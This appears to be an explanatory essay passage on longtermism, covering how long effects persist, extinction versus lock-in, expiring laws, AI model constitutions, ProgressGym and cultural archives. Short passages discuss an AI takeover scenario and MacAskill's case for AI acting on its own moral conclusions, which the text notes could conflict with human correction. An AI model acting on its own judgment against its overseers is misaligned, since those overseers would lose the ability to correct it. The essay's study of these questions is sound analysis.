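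A change can have lasting effects even in a society that never stops changing, because constant change doesn't by itself make effects fade. Suppose a society's treatment of prisoners gets one step better or one step worse each century, with equal chances. A reform that improves treatment by one step leaves it, on average, one step better in every later century than it would have been. The effect fades only if something pulls the society back. If half the gain disappears each century, less than a thousandth of it will be left after ten centuries.

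The simplest model of fading gives an effect a constant chance *r* each year of coming to an end. Its expected duration is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{1}{r}$$

If *r* is 0.001, the effect lasts a thousand years on average and has practically no chance of lasting a million. If *r* is 10⁻⁸, it lasts 100 million years on average and has a 99% chance of lasting a million. Written constitutions have lasted 17 years on average, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.06.

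Tarsney includes two kinds of events in *r*. One kind destroys what the action achieved, as when a coup ends a good constitution. The other kind would have produced the same result without the action, as when a country would have adopted the constitution 80 years later anyway. In both cases the action makes no further difference after the event. A constitution could therefore last a million years even if the effect of adopting it early ended after 80.

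Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. He estimates that public health programmes in poor countries would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. He assumes that spending the money on reducing extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure. For this second option, he counts only the benefits after those thousand years.

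If people stay on Earth and live about as well as they do now, extinction work does more good only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, which means its effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. If people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is about 0.000135, or an average duration of 7,400 years, because a growing civilisation has more to lose in later years. These limits are very sensitive to the other assumptions. If the $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system supported a hundred times as much welfare as today, an effect that lasted about 170 years would be enough even without travel to other stars.

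Nobody knows *r*, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for focusing on the long term. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *r* is 0.001 and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻⁸. The expected duration is then about a million years, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% case. Tarsney finds that once he allows for uncertainty, work to prevent extinction does far more good in expectation than public health work.

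But its advantage may depend on assumptions whose combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people think it fanatical to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do. People also disagree about the probabilities. Tarsney thinks there is at least a one in a million chance that a civilisation that settles space will support as much welfare as if it had built computers around whole stars to run happy minds. One reviewer of his paper suggested the chance might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

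### Preventing extinction or improving what survives

Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. The history of constitutions mostly supports him. But if an AGI could enforce a constitution for millions of years, *r* might be nearly as low for that constitution as for extinction.

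The value of improving a constitution depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilisation will last 100 million years on average if it survives this century. One charity can raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 100,000 years of ordinary civilisation. A second charity can add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the founders of a world government choose a constitution that makes every year 50% better while it lasts. The second charity's work is worth only half a year of ordinary civilisation if the constitution lasts a thousand years, but 50,000 years if an AGI enforces it for as long as civilisation lasts.

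The first charity's figure may also be too high. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a technological civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, our region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less. The charity's figure in the example would then fall to 25,000 years, half the figure for the lasting constitution.

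The example assumes that the two charities are equally effective, which is doubtful. Researchers know several ways to reduce the danger from pandemics. It is much less clear how to influence the founders of a world government that doesn't exist, or which constitution would make life 50% better in a million years. Preventing extinction would also save the people alive today, whatever happens later.

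MacAskill argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Longtermists who want to prevent such a takeover for the sake of the distant future are therefore assuming that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If they can make that prediction about quality, in his view, they have no strong reason to refuse to predict whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese dominance.

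Longtermists who oppose an AI takeover could reply that human futures are much more like each other than like an AI's. MacAskill thinks human futures still differ dramatically in value. His argument doesn't affect people who oppose a takeover simply because it could kill everyone they know.

Even if MacAskill is right that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, most of the uncertainty will remain. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 might give the good future a 79% or 21% chance, instead of 50%.

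The estimate describes how much events will settle, which may be more than people can influence. If an accident in 2060 determines which country leads in AI, the variance will fall even though no charity could have changed the result.

The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's earlier claim that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential. At most three centuries can each remove a third of the total variance, so on this estimate ours would be among the three most decisive centuries of all. MacAskill may have changed his mind, or the estimate and the earlier claim may use different measures, since a great deal can be settled in a century without most people having any say in it. Mogensen (2022), replying to the earlier claim in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds its definition of influence ambiguous and criticises both of the arguments for it.

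Other critics doubt the arguments about AI behind many longtermist priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the case for existential risk from AI is weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Doubts about whether AI will seek power apply less directly to lock-in, because the constitution scenario requires an AGI that does what its makers want.

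Preventing extinction can also conflict with preventing lock-in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of an intervention that might keep the world stable. But a government could use the same surveillance to make itself permanent. The paper also asks how to avoid lock-in and authoritarianism.

### One constitution and one artistic style

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to compare the long-term effects of particular events. Significance is the average value that some feature of the world adds per year. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the feature would have been absent without the event. If the feature lasts *T* years, and the event adds Δ*T* of those years and Δ*V* in total value, then

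$$\Delta V=\underbrace{\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T}}_{\text{significance}}\times\underbrace{T}_{\text{persistence}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\Delta T}{T}}_{\text{contingency}}$$

The table applies this to a constitution and a style of painting, using invented numbers. In the first row, another group would have established the same constitution 200,000 years later.

| | Significance (value per year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Total value |
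|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good constitution that an AGI enforces | 5 | 1,000,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 |
| A style that goes out of fashion | 0.01 | 50 | 100% | 0.5 |
| The same style, if AI systems keep using it | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| The same, if AI would have found the style within 1,000 years anyway | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

AI could make the style last much longer, but AI systems that tried millions of styles would probably have found this one without the painter. The constitution gets the highest total mainly because it affects people's lives much more each year. A bad constitution's total could be minus a million. A style can also matter more than it seems to. For example, a way of telling stories that made cruelty look noble could have large negative significance.

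Multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a constitution has a 50% chance of failing after ten years, in which case nobody else would have written it, and a 50% chance of lasting a million years, in which case others would have adopted it at the same time anyway. Its average persistence is about 500,000 years and its average contingency is 50%. Multiplying these gives 250,000 years added by the founders, but they added only five on average. MacAskill and colleagues warn about this error and avoid it by calculating contingency as the expected added years divided by the expected total.

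MacAskill and colleagues' main formula also works poorly for events that improve something without making it last longer. If the founders make a constitution fairer but don't change its lifespan, Δ*T* is zero and the significance is undefined. They suggest another version that defines contingency as the proportional change in value. They present the framework as a useful heuristic and accept that it may not suit every decision.

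### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists many possible actions and warns that many may be misguided or even harmful. To make coups harder, for example, companies could train AI systems to refuse to help with them, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers. Governments could delay claims to other star systems, or slow AI progress at its fastest stage. Some of these ideas could easily backfire. A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down without being overtaken, but it could also become the dominant power that a permanent constitution requires.

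One proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The AGI in the constitution scenario could enforce an expiry date as reliably as any other clause. MacAskill thinks the idea is most compelling where we don't yet know the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space.

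His main example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the rulers of a state run by AGI would have far more to lose at each renewal than Intelsat's members did.

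An expiry clause shortens the life of good laws as well as bad ones. If a law needs renewal every 20 years and has a 90% chance of getting it each time, it will last 200 years on average and have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. That would be welcome for a law that treated all AI systems as property, but not for a ban on torture.

What happens when a law expires also matters. If nothing replaces it, citizens may renew almost anything to avoid chaos. If its powers pass to the president, the president will have a reason to block renewal. Regular revision has similar risks, as presidents showed when they used amendments to remove their own term limits.

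Forethought also suggests measuring a law's term in computation instead of years, because AI could cause a decade of change in months. If the world's computation doubled every year, a law that expired after 1,000 times the first year's computation would last about ten years. But whoever controlled the computers could make the law expire sooner by doing more computation.

### The documents that guide AI models

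AI companies already write documents that describe the values and behaviour they want their models to have. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution for its model Claude. The companies can rewrite these documents at any time, so the current versions are not locked in.

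They could still have lasting effects if people used them as the starting point for a more powerful system's constitution. Later models could also learn from them directly, as other companies' models seem to have learned about Sydney from published text.

MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and motivated to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He argues that a slightly mistaken way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, whereas a system with slightly mistaken values would probably try to keep them. An AI with good character could also push back when a leader asked for help with a cruel plan. If AI did take over, its values would determine what happened to us.

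People may find it harder to correct an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions. MacAskill accepts that this kind of moral independence could conflict with human correction, but he doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable, uncontroversial models. It is unclear how much a document's exact wording affects a trained model, and even less clear how much it would affect that model's successors.

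A more modest step would be for companies to keep every version of these documents and publish their reasons for each change. Anyone who later had to interpret a clause could then tell a deliberate decision from careless drafting. This would do little harm unless every company copied one well-explained document, making AI systems' values more alike.

### Training AI to follow moral change

Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym, a simulation of nine centuries of values, partly to find out whether training can stop an AI from preserving the moral mistakes of its own time. One test measures how closely an AI keeps up with people's values as they change from century to century, and another measures how well it predicts the values of later centuries.

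They compared two approaches. The first retrains the AI on each century's preferences. The second forecasts the next century's preferences from the trend and trains the AI on the forecast. For example, if approval of a punishment fell from 80% to 60% from one century to the next, a straight-line forecast would put it at 40% in the century after.

Forecasting had no consistent advantage over simple retraining. On the test of anticipating later values, the best score was 31.7 for simple retraining and 31.3 for forecasting, both with the same training method. With a different method, forecasting scored 29.5 and simple retraining 23.3. In some runs, forecasting damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Nearly all their texts are in English, and their simulated people reflect the values of past centuries only to a limited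 extent.

Even an accurate forecast of future values could be dangerous, because values can get worse. If engineers in Germany in 1938 had trained an AI to continue the trend of the previous ten years, it would have become more antisemitic. An AI would need some way to distinguish progress from other change, and a trend can't provide one. Using forecasts only as warnings would be safer. If a forecast differed greatly from what a company's value document required, people could investigate why before changing anything.

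### Keeping culture varied

A varied culture could matter to longtermists even if no single song or story lasts, because it leaves more options open to whoever makes a permanent choice.

Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies with binding power over the kinds of cultural AI that companies may release. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples. The assemblies would set a minimum level of diversity for AI output, and outside auditors would check the models' training data. Companies would also have to share licensing revenue with human creators. An international body would coordinate the rules, because AI songs and companions cross borders easily.

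Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly over more categories. If people write songs in eight equally common styles, the entropy is 3 bits. If AI uses only four, also equally common, its entropy is 2 bits and its diversity score is two-thirds (2 divided by 3). But if people also drop to four styles, the score rises to 1, even though half the human styles have disappeared. Sahoo recognises that the minimum would need adjusting if AI made human culture less diverse.

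Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and its formal proofs establish little. One shows only that a new kind of AI can't harm culture while regulators are keeping it off the market. Sahoo also lists several ways the scheme could go wrong. Assemblies that tried to define a community's values could freeze a culture whose members disagree and change their minds. Organised groups could take control of the assemblies, and poorer countries might not be able to afford them. A community could also freely choose to let AI play a larger part in its culture.

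A government that licenses cultural AI could abuse its power to decide which systems reach the public, and a would-be dictator would find that power very useful. Supporting human artists, or AI models in small languages, would do less to prevent a large shift towards machine culture but would give the government less control over what people read and hear.

### Archives for starting again

A catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. Forethought warns that such a catastrophe might also destroy today's democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and less open to others' moral views. An archive could give survivors a record of how earlier societies grew food, treated disease and removed bad rulers. The Arctic World Archive, in a former coal mine in Svalbard, already stores data on photographic film.

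Making an archive last may be easier than making it readable. Microsoft's glass plates might survive centuries of neglect, but survivors of a catastrophe would need a special microscope and software to read them. A useful archive would have to start with large print and pictures, then explain how to build the tools to read the rest. It would also need copies in several places.

There is little direct evidence that an archive would speed up recovery. Researchers could test part of the idea cheaply by giving volunteers an archive but no internet access and seeing whether they could make soap, purify water or repair a generator.

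In the framework's terms, much of science has low contingency, because survivors would probably rediscover it eventually. An archive of it might save them centuries of work and prevent many early deaths but leave the distant future much the same. Nobody would rediscover a particular language, poem or legal tradition. The contents most useful in the first decade may therefore differ from those whose loss would be permanent, and an archive with enough space should include both.

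An archive can't make anyone obey it, so it carries much less risk of lock-in than an AGI that enforces a constitution. The main danger is that it could help survivors build weapons before they had a government able to control those weapons. An archive that included the weights of a powerful AI would be more dangerous, because the first group to get the AI running might use it to rule everyone else.
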